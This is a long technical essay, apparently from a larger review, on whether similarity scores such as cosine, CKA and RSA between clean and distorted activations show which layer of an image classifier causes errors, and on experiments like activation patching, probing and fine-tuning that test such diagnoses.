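The harmful change looks negligible by both scores, while the harmless one looks enormous. The same thing can happen after a ReLU, even though its outputs are never negative. If the decision depends on whether unit 2 or unit 3 is larger, changing the activations from (10, 0.5, 0) to (10, 0, 0.5) reverses the decision, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.998.

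### High similarity with a lost feature

The best defence of the first assumption is that high enough similarity does guarantee the same answer. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the clean activations in the last layer before the class scores, $\delta$ the change caused by the distortion, and $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ the weights for the correct class and a rival. If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ on the clean picture, the rival can't overtake it as long as

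$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|} < \frac{m}{\|\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

In the cat example, the limit is a relative distance of 0.05, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9988 for vectors of equal length. A cosine of 0.995 is below that threshold, even though it looks high on a plot.

Changes above the limit are often harmless too, because most of the change may lie in directions that don't affect the decision. In a layer of 4,096 units, a change in a random direction typically has 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. At a relative distance of 0.10, the part of the change that affects the cat decision would be about 30 times too small to flip it. High similarity is therefore fairly reassuring if the change in activations is close to random. It is much less reassuring for adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses to change the decision,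 and blur probably falls in between.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes more generally that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. It measures functional similarity by stitching, which trains a layer to connect one network's activations to another network's later layers. If two sets of activations agree on a detailed task, they also agree on any coarser task derived from it. But this only helps if the similarity score covers the details that the decision depends on. A frozen network also has no trained layer to translate the distorted activations.

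CKA doesn't focus on those details. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) links several similarity measures to statistics of linear decoding, and for linear CKA we can derive a simple version of the link. Give each image a random target value, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of these values. Now build a readout for each condition by adding up the images' centred activations, each multiplied by its target. With $K = \tilde{X}\tilde{X}^T$ and $L = \tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}^T$, the readouts' outputs are $K\mathbf{z}$ on clean images and $L\mathbf{z}$ on distorted ones. If the targets are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

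$$\mathbb{E}\big[(K\mathbf{z}) \cdot (L\mathbf{z})\big] = \operatorname{tr}(KL)$$

which is the numerator of CKA. CKA therefore measures how well the two conditions agree on average over all possible tasks, whereas a classifier has to perform only one.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much information a layer can lose before the loss is detectable in a similarity score. They took activations from BERT, a text network, and deleted their principal components (directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the smallest. They called the loss detectable once the distance from the original activations exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random starting weights. They also measured how accurately a linear probe could classify film reviews as positive or negative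 from the remaining activations. In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the loss is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | About 55% | 75% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It is sensitive to smaller components than CKA is, but it still failed to detect a drop of almost ten percentage points. The threshold is lenient for a frozen network, which gives identical activations each time it receives the same image, so a researcher could reasonably treat much smaller distances as meaningful and might detect the loss sooner.

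### Simple features dominate the score

Small components can matter because the features a network relies on most don't always produce the largest variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to compute two unrelated features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new lists.

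In the second-to-last layer, the easy feature nevertheless explained far more of the variance than the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

Part of the reason is the order in which networks learn features. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that networks tend to learn simpler features first and represent early-learned features more strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

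Suppose an easy feature accounts for 60% of a layer's variance and a hard one for 5%. If a distortion replaces the easy feature with random values, the average cosine between centred activations falls to about 0.40, but if it replaces the hard feature, the cosine falls only to about 0.95. Either change would reduce the output that depends on the replaced feature to guessing.

Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in several kinds of network, including ResNets and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them. We therefore can't assume we know which features a photo classifier represents weakly. But if the arrangement of an object's parts is harder to compute than its colour, a distortion could plausibly destroy the network's representation of the arrangement while the similarity score stays high.

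### Low similarity without damage

A fall in similarity is most convincing near the output, where few later layers remain that could compensate for it. If harmless distortions of the same size barely change the late layers, a large fall there under a harmful distortion is reasonable evidence that something important has changed in those layers.

This defence is weaker for earlier layers, since Vasiljevic and colleagues' VGG-16 tolerates blur even though its early activations are dissimilar. Stitching experiments also suggest that a low similarity score doesn't necessarily mean later layers can't use the activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that stitched networks can perform well even when CKA and similar scores differ between them.

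In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyzed two-layer linear networks mathematically and found that networks with similar representations can compute different functions, and that networks can compute similar functions using different representations. Only the second finding applies fully to a frozen network. Two separate networks can compute different functions from identical activations because their output weights differ, but a frozen network uses the same weights for the clean and distorted inputs.

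Braun and colleagues also found that a network can tolerate input noise or generalise well without task-specific representations. Even in a robust network, a similarity score may therefore partly reflect activity that doesn't affect the answer. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must use task-specific representations, so a fall in similarity might be more informative in those networks.

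In the last layer before the class scores, a researcher can check directly whether a change matters. The distortion changes the correct class's lead over a rival by exactly $(\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b) \cdot \delta$. In the harmless cat example, $\delta$ is (−20, 0) and the decision weights, $\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b$, are (0, 1), so the lead doesn't change. In earlier layers, the gradient of the lead can replace the decision weights, but the result is accurate only for small changes because the later layers are nonlinear.

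### A late fall with an early cause

Even when the late change causes the wrong answer, the original loss may have occurred in an earlier layer. Suppose a distortion has already reversed the sign of unit 2 at the first of three layers. The second layer doubles unit 2. The third divides unit 1 by 10 and multiplies unit 2 by 10.

| Layer | Clean | Distorted | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0.5) | (10, −0.5) | 0.995 |
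| 2 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.980 |
| 3 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.980 |

The sign is already wrong at layer 1, but the error only becomes visible at layer 3, where similarity falls sharply and the gain is largest, at 10 compared with 2 for layer 2.

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), the researchers disabled part of the first convolutional layer, so they knew where the damage was. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for the worst-affected class and by 0.4 for the least affected. The distortion in the worst-affected class's activations appeared to grow through the layers, leaving the class harder to distinguish in the output layer. The experiment damaged the network rather than its input, but a small loss in an early layer of an intact network could grow in the same way. The missing panda ear is a possible example, since the researchers later traced it to an earlier layer.

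Layer 3 could still be at fault for being so sensitive to unit 2, depending on what unit 2 does on clean images. If unit 2 is usually positive for cats and negative for dogs, layer 3 has to amplify it to classify them, and the fault lies with whatever reversed the sign. If unit 2 usually carries no useful information, layer 3 is amplifying noise and would be a sensible place to make a repair. The similarity curve is the same in both cases.

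### Do the scores track accuracy?

Similarity scores could still be useful if they usually rose and fell with accuracy, even though we can construct exceptions. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found little work on how representational similarity relates to functional similarity. Ding and colleagues provide some of the most systematic evidence.

They trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting weights, and measured each network's accuracy on the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they took the most accurate network as a reference. They then tested whether networks whose activations were further from the reference's also had a larger gap in accuracy. A score that tracked robustness well would give a rank correlation close to 1. These are averages over the networks' 14 layers:

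| Corruption | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.171 | 0.161 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| Motion blur | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Defocus blur | −0.025 | 0.021 |
| Contrast | −0.225 | −0.145 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

Most of the correlations are near zero. The correlations for contrast distortions are negative, which means networks with more similar activations tended to differ more in accuracy.

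Ding and colleagues compared separately trained networks and found that the similarity between two networks on clean images is a poor guide to how their robustness compares. They didn't test whether the similarity between one network's activations on a clean image and on its blurred copy predicts an error on that copy. Their test could be adapted to a single frozen network by ranking distorted images by their similarity to the originals and checking whether this ranking predicts how much the correct class's lead shrinks.

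The scores did better in other tests. Ding and colleagues found correlations with probe accuracy between 0.36 and 0.51 when they compared layers at different depths of the ResNets. For text networks that differed only in the random seed used in fine-tuning, the correlation with accuracy on a set of misleading sentences was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Accuracy on those sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and Ding and colleagues suggest that smaller differences in accuracy may partly explain the weak results elsewhere. Similarity scores may therefore track large functional differences reasonably well, but not subtler ones.

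### Different features, similar distance tables

Two sets of activations can also have a high RSA score when they represent different features. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position revealed the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it wasn't, so they had learned almost nothing else that helped them classify the images.

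In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the ordinary network's activations also had pixels far apart in the image. When the test images included the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks at the last convolutional layer was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels without matching these distances. On images without the pixels, the score was low for every version.

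Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, because one feature reproduces the distances produced by another. They call the dependence on the choice of test images a modulation effect. They arranged the pixels deliberately, but argue that natural images could produce similar coincidences because categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats, for example, are more like each other than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

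RSA could also give a high score when a network uses different features for clean and distorted images. A network might arrange photographs by texture and drawings by outline, and still place dogs near cats in both. The RSA score would be high even though the drawings activated none of the texture features. Within one frozen network, cosine similarity would probably reveal the difference, because different features usually activate different units.

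CKA can also miss differences in how individual units respond. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits so that their units responded sharply to single classes, whereas units in the baseline networks responded to several classes to varying degrees. CKA relative to the baseline was 0.976 for both kinds of network, and RSA was 0.961 for the sharply tuned ones and 0.958 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

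### When relative and absolute measures disagree

Changing from similarity to a measure based on the network's own readout doesn't remove the problem of interpretation. Shu divided the last 512 channels of the pet classifier into two groups, according to whether their weights raise or lower the score of the class chosen on the clean image. Shu then edited the background and measured how each group's contribution to that score changed. If the changes are $P$ and $N$, the ratio

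$$R = \frac{(P+N)^2}{P^2+N^2}$$

is below 1 when they partly cancel. Averages over 444 images were:

| Images | Accuracy | $R$ for background edits | Squared net effect of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.6% | 0.906 | 0.00351 |
| Strongest noise | 34.7% | 0.593 | 0.00150 |
| Strongest blur | 25.9% | 0.619 | 0.00559 |

Under blur, the squared net effect of the background edits rose by 59% even though the two groups cancelled more. The greater cancellation therefore doesn't show that the network had become better at ignoring the background. Both can increase together. For example, if $P$ and $N$ go from 3 and −2 to 12 and −9, $R$ falls from 0.08 to 0.04 while the net effect triples from 1 to 3.

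Noise also increased the cancellation, but it reduced the net effect. Accuracy collapsed in both cases, so neither more cancellation nor a larger background effect is a general explanation. These results measure sensitivity to background edits at the end of the network, not similarity between clean and blurred activations. Shu leaves open what happens in earlier layers. The results are still a good reason to report absolute changes alongside relative scores such as cosine.

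### Where to intervene first

In a network whose layers form a single chain, such as VGG-16, a distortion that changes the answer must also change every layer's activations at least slightly. An early layer could therefore still cause the error even if its activations for the clean and distorted inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and a fall to 0.3 at a late layer doesn't establish that the error starts there.

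The similarity curve on its own supports a hypothesis about where to intervene. If similarity falls most steeply between layers 10 and 11, it makes sense to start with the units in layer 10 whose changes layer 11 amplifies most, and then trace those changes back through earlier layers, because the cause may lie several layers before the drop.

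## Which experiments can confirm that a layer is at fault?

A similarity curve is only an observation, so confirming that a layer is at fault requires an experiment that changes the network or its activations. A researcher can restore some of the layer's clean activations, train a new readout on it, fine-tune selected layers, or train the network to keep its clean and distorted activations similar. Any of these experiments can give a positive result for a layer that didn't cause the error, so each needs controls.

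### Restoring a whole layer

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the clean image and stores its activations, then runs it on the distorted copy up to a chosen layer. They replace some or all of that layer's activations with the stored clean ones, run the later layers with their weights frozen, and check whether the network now gives the correct answer.

Replacing all of a layer's activations says nothing about location in a network like VGG-16, where each layer takes its input only from the previous one. If layer $k$ outputs $\mathbf{x}_k$ on the clean image, the patched run computes

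$$f_L(\cdots f_{k+1}(\mathbf{x}_k)) = f(\text{clean image})$$

and this holds for every $k$. The clean answer returns at layer 1, at layer 13 and everywhere in between, even if the distorted picture is completely black. The reverse patch, which puts a whole layer of distorted activations into the clean run, reproduces the distorted answer at every depth for the same reason.

A patch of clean activations is informative only if some of the distorted signal still reaches later layers. The researcher can restore just a few channels, a few positions in the grid, or what a single residual block adds to its input. The clean and distorted activations must also match position by position, which they do for blur and noise but not when the image's tiles are shuffled.

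### Restoring some of the filters

In *DeepCorrect*, the researchers patched AlexNet one filter at a time. They gave filter $j$ in layer $i$ a correction priority,

$$\tau(i,j) = p_{\text{swp}}(i,j) - p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the network's accuracy on distorted images and $p_{\text{swp}}(i,j)$ is its accuracy once that filter has its clean output back. They calculated the priorities on 5,000 ImageNet training images, five from each class, and ranked the filters in each layer.

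AlexNet classified 56.9% of clean images correctly, but 23.1% of blurred images and 23.8% of noisy ones, averaged over six strengths of each distortion. Restoring the top-ranked half of the filters in any one layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. The results for ResNet-18 were similar.

If a layer counts as broken when repairing it restores correct answers, then every convolutional layer in AlexNet is broken, which makes the idea of a single broken layer hard to defend. This is unsurprising because the distorted signal passes through all of them, and clean activations at any depth block part of it. To compare layers fairly, one could restore channels that account for the same share of the squared change in each layer's activations, say 10%, and see where this recovers the most accuracy.

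The ranking is more useful within a layer. Among the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer, those with the highest priority under blur mostly respond to edges at particular orientations and ignore colour. Under noise, the top half is a mix of edge filters and filters that respond to blobs of particular colours. This matches how blur and noise affect simple filters.

The researchers conclude that some filters in each layer are more susceptible to distortion than the rest. The natural control is to restore a random half of the filters. Restoring any half brings in a lot of information from the clean picture, so part of the recovery would probably occur without ranking the filters by susceptibility.

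The clean picture may also supply information that the distorted one no longer contains. *DeepCorrect* partly deals with this in its second stage, which replaces the clean outputs with correction units, small stacks of convolutional layers trained to repair the top-ranked filters' distorted outputs. A correction unit has no access to the clean picture. If it restores the right answer on new images, the distorted activations and what the unit learned about typical images must together have contained enough information to do so.

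Filters can also duplicate one another's work, which complicates the priorities. Suppose two channels both respond to ears, and a distortion changes both from 1 to 0. The effect of patching one of them depends on whether the next layer needs one active ear channel or two:

| The next layer needs | Restore one channel in the distorted run | Remove one channel from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel | The answer is repaired | Nothing changes |
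| Both channels | Nothing changes | The answer breaks |

In the first case, both channels get a high correction priority, although the clean network would still work without either one. In the second, both get a priority of zero, although the network needs both. Patching in both directions reveals the difference, as does restoring channels in pairs.

### Patching adversarial images

A student project at Stanford applied patching to adversarial images. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, attacked 256 ImageNet photographs so that GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label. They then restored one filter at a time and measured the correct class's lead over the attacker's class, $m$, in three runs:

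$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{adversarial}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{adversarial}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean lead, and 0 means it does nothing. In one example, the average filter had an effect of 0.002, while a single filter near the end of the network had an effect of 0.208. Across all 256 images, the best filter's effect exceeded the average by 0.200.

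An effect of that size often isn't enough to correct the label. If the correct class leads by 10 on the clean image and trails by 15 on the adversarial one, an effect of 0.2 still leaves it trailing by 10. Only an effect above 0.6 would put it back in the lead. Restoring small groups of connected filters, most with only two or three filters, worked somewhat better, with an average effect of 0.261. In one case, restoring a group changed the answer from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence.

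Rathi and Yu found no filter that mattered for every attack. Across the 256 images, they found 184 different best filters. They found 54 when they attacked a single image with 256 target labels, and 87 when they attacked 256 images with a single target label. Which filter matters evidently depends on both the image and the target label.

Of the 256 best filters, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and adversarial images similarly in its early layers. That may be true, but patching one filter at a time would favour late layers even if it were not. Restoring all 64 filters in the first layer must have an effect of 1, because everything later depends on them. If the harm is spread evenly over those filters and their effects add up, each has an effect of about 0.016 and looks unimportant. The late cluster therefore shows where a few filters account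 for much of the harm, but the change could have begun earlier.

### One residual block at a time

Residual networks allow a more precise patch. Each residual block adds its own contribution $F_k$ to the activations it receives, so apart from any ReLU after the addition,

$$\mathbf{x}_k = \mathbf{x}_{k-1} + F_k(\mathbf{x}_{k-1})$$

The researcher can restore $F_k$ to its clean value and leave $\mathbf{x}_{k-1}$ distorted. This no longer guarantees the clean answer, because the distorted signal can bypass the block.

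Even if patching a block corrects the output, that block may only have passed on an earlier block's error. Suppose block 1 contributes an ear signal $e$, which is 1 on a clean picture of a cat and 0 on a blurred one. Block 2 adds $4e - 2$ to the cat's lead over the dog, so the lead is 2 on the clean picture and −2 on the blurred one.

| Patch in the blurred run | Ear signal | Cat's lead |
|---|---|---|
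| None | 0 | −2 |
| Restore block 1, recompute block 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Restore block 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Restore block 1, keep block 2's blurred contribution | 1 | −2 |

Restoring either block repairs the answer, so we can't tell from the second and third rows which one is at fault. The last row shows that block 1 affects the lead only through block 2. Block 2 also responds to a missing ear just as it would on a clean picture without ears. The ear signal must therefore have been lost in block 1 or earlier, and patching only block 2 would have led us to blame the wrong block.

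### Probes trained on clean and distorted activations

Patching tests whether a change in activations affects the answer. Linear probes can test whether information about the class is still present in a layer after the distortion. Three accuracies are needed at each layer:

- $A_{cc}$, for a probe trained and tested on clean activations
- $A_{cd}$, for the same probe tested on distorted activations
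- $A_{dd}$, for a new probe trained and tested on distorted activations.

The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$A_{cc} - A_{cd} = \underbrace{(A_{cc} - A_{dd})}_{\text{no longer linearly readable}} + \underbrace{(A_{dd} - A_{cd})}_{\text{changed format}}$$

The second part is the accuracy that retraining the probe recovers. The class information is still in the activations, but a readout fitted to clean images decodes it poorly. For example, Singer and colleagues' manmade–natural classifiers didn't transfer from photos to line drawings, but retraining them on the drawings worked.

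Here are invented accuracies for a network in which each layer depends only on the one before:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probe, clean images | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Clean probe, distorted images | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Retrained probe, distorted images | 68% | 80% | 55% |
| No longer linearly readable | 2 points | 5 points | 40 points |
| Changed format | 8 points | 30 points | 20 points |

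Retraining the probe at layer 8 recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the class information has largely survived to that point. By layer 12, most of it is no longer in a form that a linear probe can use. These results would support the claim that the layers after 8 mishandle usable features. But the clean probe already fails badly at layer 8, so something must have changed the features into an unfamiliar format before they reached layer 9.

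Low accuracy from a retrained linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing, because a later layer may extract what the probe can't. The retrained probe reaches 68% at layer 4 and 80% at layer 8, but layer 4 must contain at least as much information as layer 8. The best retrained accuracy at any later layer is therefore a better guide to what a layer contains than the layer's own accuracy.

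Both probes should have the same number of training images. A clean image and its distorted copy should either both be in the training set or both be in the test set. Otherwise, the new probe may partly recognise individual images.

### What probe studies have found

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained both kinds of probe on frozen ResNets and vision transformers. With probes trained on CIFAR-10-C, the best intermediate layer beat the layer just before the class scores by 6.3 percentage points in ResNets and 1.3 points in transformers. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the differences were 1.6 points in ResNets and −0.2 points in transformers. The ResNets' last layers therefore made some of the information harder to read, while the transformers' last layers did so only slightly, if at all.

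They also found that clean-trained probes on intermediate layers often performed nearly as well as a retrained probe on the last layer. This suggests the format changes less in the middle of a network than at the end. However, they used shifted images to choose which intermediate layer to report, so someone with only clean images might not have found the best one.

In the larger of two 2026 studies on transformers, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 activations from 15 vision networks and tested them on five corruptions at three severities. As severity increased, the most accurate probes were in earlier layers, and their advantage over the network's final output grew. The researchers chose these probes by test accuracy, so the reported advantage is an upper limit.

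That result comes from probes trained on clean images, so it can't show whether information was lost or only changed format. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, helps distinguish the two. It probed one vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and apparently trained a separate probe for each dataset, including the corrupted ones. On heavily corrupted images, probes on the last layers did worse than probes on intermediate layers, so a new readout at the end of the network would not have recovered everything available in the intermediate layers.

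Much of the lost accuracy was also still missing at the best depth. With probes on the transformer's block outputs, the best layer reached 92.1% on clean CIFAR-10 but only 67.8% under motion blur and 59.8% under speckle noise. Part of this gap may come from having less training data, since CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted copy of the 10,000 test images and the clean training set has 50,000. Even so, the gap is large for a change of format alone to explain.

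A transformer "layer" also contains several places to put a probe. Under speckle noise, the best probe on the activations inside a block's feedforward network (a pair of fully connected layers) reached 63.4%, 3.6 points more than the best probe on a block's output. This may be partly because these activations have four times as many entries. A researcher should therefore probe more than one place inside the block before saying that information has disappeared at layer 9 of a transformer.

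When the researchers fine-tuned the whole transformer on each dataset, probes again worked best on the last layers. The late decline evidently depends on how well the deep layers fit the images they receive, and is not a fixed property of those layers.

### Fine-tuning early or late layers

Fine-tuning changes the layers themselves. The researcher retrains one group of layers on correctly labeled distorted images, keeps the rest frozen, and repeats this for each group. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this surgical fine-tuning in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned either one of its three convolutional blocks or its last layer on 1,000 corrupted images.

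On corrupted images, tuning only the first block worked best. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 79.9% when all layers were tuned, and to 82.8% when only the best block was tuned. On corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 50.7% with all layers tuned and to 51.6% with only the best block tuned. Tuning a middle block worked best when the test images showed different subtypes of the same classes, such as other kinds of vegetable. Tuning the last layer worked best when the researchers kept the images and reassigned the labels.

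At first sight, this contradicts the idea that a network detects the features in a blurred or noisy picture and combines them wrongly. If the late layers are at fault, why does retraining the early ones work so well? A result in the same paper suggests an answer. Take a two-layer network that computes $\mathbf{v}^T\phi(B\mathbf{x})$, and suppose the distortion multiplies every image by an invertible matrix $A$. Replacing the first layer's weights $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ gives

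$$\mathbf{v}^T\phi(BA^{-1}A\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v}^T\phi(B\mathbf{x})$$

so the network gives its clean answers again. This works for any $B$ and $\mathbf{v}$, including those of a network whose layers all did exactly what training required of them. The first layer is a good place for a repair because the distortion enters there. Its success tells us little about which layer was oversensitive to the change.

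Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew where the fault was. They added random noise to the weights of one part of the ResNet-26 and then tuned each part in turn. The table gives the accuracies after tuning.

| Part tuned | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
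| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All layers | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the damage was in a convolutional block, tuning that block clearly beat tuning any other single part, so the method can find a fault under favourable conditions. But when the last layer was damaged, tuning block 3 worked just as well as tuning the last layer, because block 3 could adapt its outputs to the faulty layer. More fundamentally, a distorted image doesn't damage any weights, so the test with known faults may not be a good model of failures on distorted images.

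The amount of data can also change which layers look best to tune. Fine-tuning the whole network on only 1,000 images can overfit, and the advantage of tuning just the first block shrank with more images. A fair comparison between early and late layers needs the same images for both, and ideally several amounts of data.

Other results confirm that the best place to tune depends on the change in the images. Lee and colleagues tuned parts of a CLIP vision transformer on two sets of real-world images:

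| Part tuned | Tissue scans from other hospitals | Satellite images from other regions and years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| First layer only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 38.9% |

The scans differ mainly in lighting and colour, and retraining the first layer worked best for them. The satellite images differ more in the shape and spacing of buildings, and retraining the later layers helped most there. Line drawings seem closer to the satellite images, since retraining VGG-16's later layers was enough to fix most of its failures on them.

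Different repairs can also succeed on the same distortion. When Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned all of VGG-16 on blur, its early activations for sharp and blurred images stayed dissimilar while its late ones became alike, which suggests that the later layers made much of the correction. Lee and colleagues got their best results on corruptions by fine-tuning only the first block. Successful fine-tuning shows that changing particular layers is enough to repair the network, but changing other layers may also be enough.

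Retraining can be more informative when it fails. If a researcher freezes the layers up to $k$, retrains all the later ones on plenty of distorted images and still gets poor accuracy, the frozen layers probably don't pass on the information the later layers need. With only a few training images, overfitting could also explain the poor accuracy.

### Training for similarity

If low similarity causes errors, training a network to keep its clean and distorted activations similar should reduce errors. *Suppress and Diversify* tests something close to this. During the first epochs of training, the method compares the outputs of the first stage's filters on clean images and on copies with altered contrast and noise. It keeps the version of the filters with the best score, which combines CKA similarity with a bonus for later epochs. It then replaces the less stable half of these filters with rearranged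 copies of the more stable half, freezes all the filters in the stage and trains the rest of the network as usual.

The researchers tested several versions in a ResNet-18. ImageNet-C is ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| Selection by CKA only | 69.3% | 33.5% |
| Selection by CKA, plus rearranged copies | 68.6% | 34.8% |
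| The same with absolute differences instead of CKA | 67.4% | 36.8% |

The full method raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 0.6. In a ResNet-50, it also raised the CKA between clean and corrupted activations at every depth measured. Similarity and robustness increased together, but selecting filters for similarity accounts for only 0.6 points of the gain. The rest came with the rearranged copies, which may help for reasons other than similarity. In eight runs of the full method with different random seeds, accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so the 0.6-point gain from selecting filters could easily be chance.

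Selecting by absolute differences gave the greatest robustness but also reduced accuracy on clean images more. This may be because a filter that barely responds to anything also has small differences between clean and corrupted images. Similarity is therefore a sensible training target only alongside accuracy on clean images.

Depth mattered too: the method reached 34.8% on ImageNet-C when applied to the first stage, but only 30.6%, worse than ordinary training, at the deepest of five positions. *Suppress and Diversify* attributes this to the need to remove unstable features before later layers build on them. Clean accuracy also fell, to 66.5%, so freezing a group of late filters in the first epochs might also have prevented them from learning.

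A more direct test would add the squared relative distance at a chosen layer $l$ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\|\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{x}_i\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ weights the similarity term. The essential control is a network trained on the same clean and distorted images with $\lambda = 0$, because training on distorted images could improve robustness by itself. Even if the similarity term clearly helps, the result applies to a newly trained network, which may not fail in the same way as the original.

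### A protocol

Suppose a similarity curve suggests that the features at layer $k$ survive a distortion and the later layers combine them wrongly. The following steps test this diagnosis, starting with the one that takes the least work.

1. **Compare failures with successes.** Choose $k$ on one set of images and use different images from here on. Plot separate curves for the distorted images that the network misclassifies and those it still gets right, matched for confidence on their clean versions. If the two curves fall equally after $k$, the fall doesn't explain the errors, and the curve gives no support to the diagnosis.

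2. **Train a new probe on distorted activations at layer $k$.** Compare it with a clean probe on clean images, and try a nonlinear probe if the linear one does poorly. The diagnosis is in serious trouble if the new probe stays far below the clean one and no retrained probe at a later layer does better, because the features probably haven't survived.

3. **Test the clean probe on the same distorted activations.** If it fails where the new probe succeeds, the information has survived but its format had already changed by layer $k$. That refutes the claim that the later layers received intact features, and the search should move to earlier layers.

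4. **Patch a few channels at layer $k$.** Look for a small group whose clean activations bring back the correct answer. The group should work better than equally many random channels, and better than the same channels taken from a clean image of another class. Then run clean images with this group fixed at its average activation. A sharp drop in accuracy refutes the diagnosis, because the distortion had already damaged a feature that the network needs. If accuracy hardly changes, the later layers may be giving too much weight to something unimportant, although other channels could also be duplicating the feature.

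5. **Freeze the layers up to $k$ and fine-tune the rest.** Use plenty of distorted images, and check accuracy on clean images afterwards. Poor accuracy on new distorted images counts strongly against the diagnosis, since even retrained later layers can't use what layer $k$ gives them. For comparison, fine-tune only the early layers on the same images. Their success wouldn't refute the diagnosis, because early layers can undo a distortion whether or not they were at fault.

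6. **Train new copies of the network with a similarity term after layer $k$.** Compare them with copies trained on the same images without the term. If similarity after $k$ rises but accuracy on distorted images doesn't, the low similarity was probably a side effect of the distortion and not the cause of the errors. This step comes last because it takes several full training runs.
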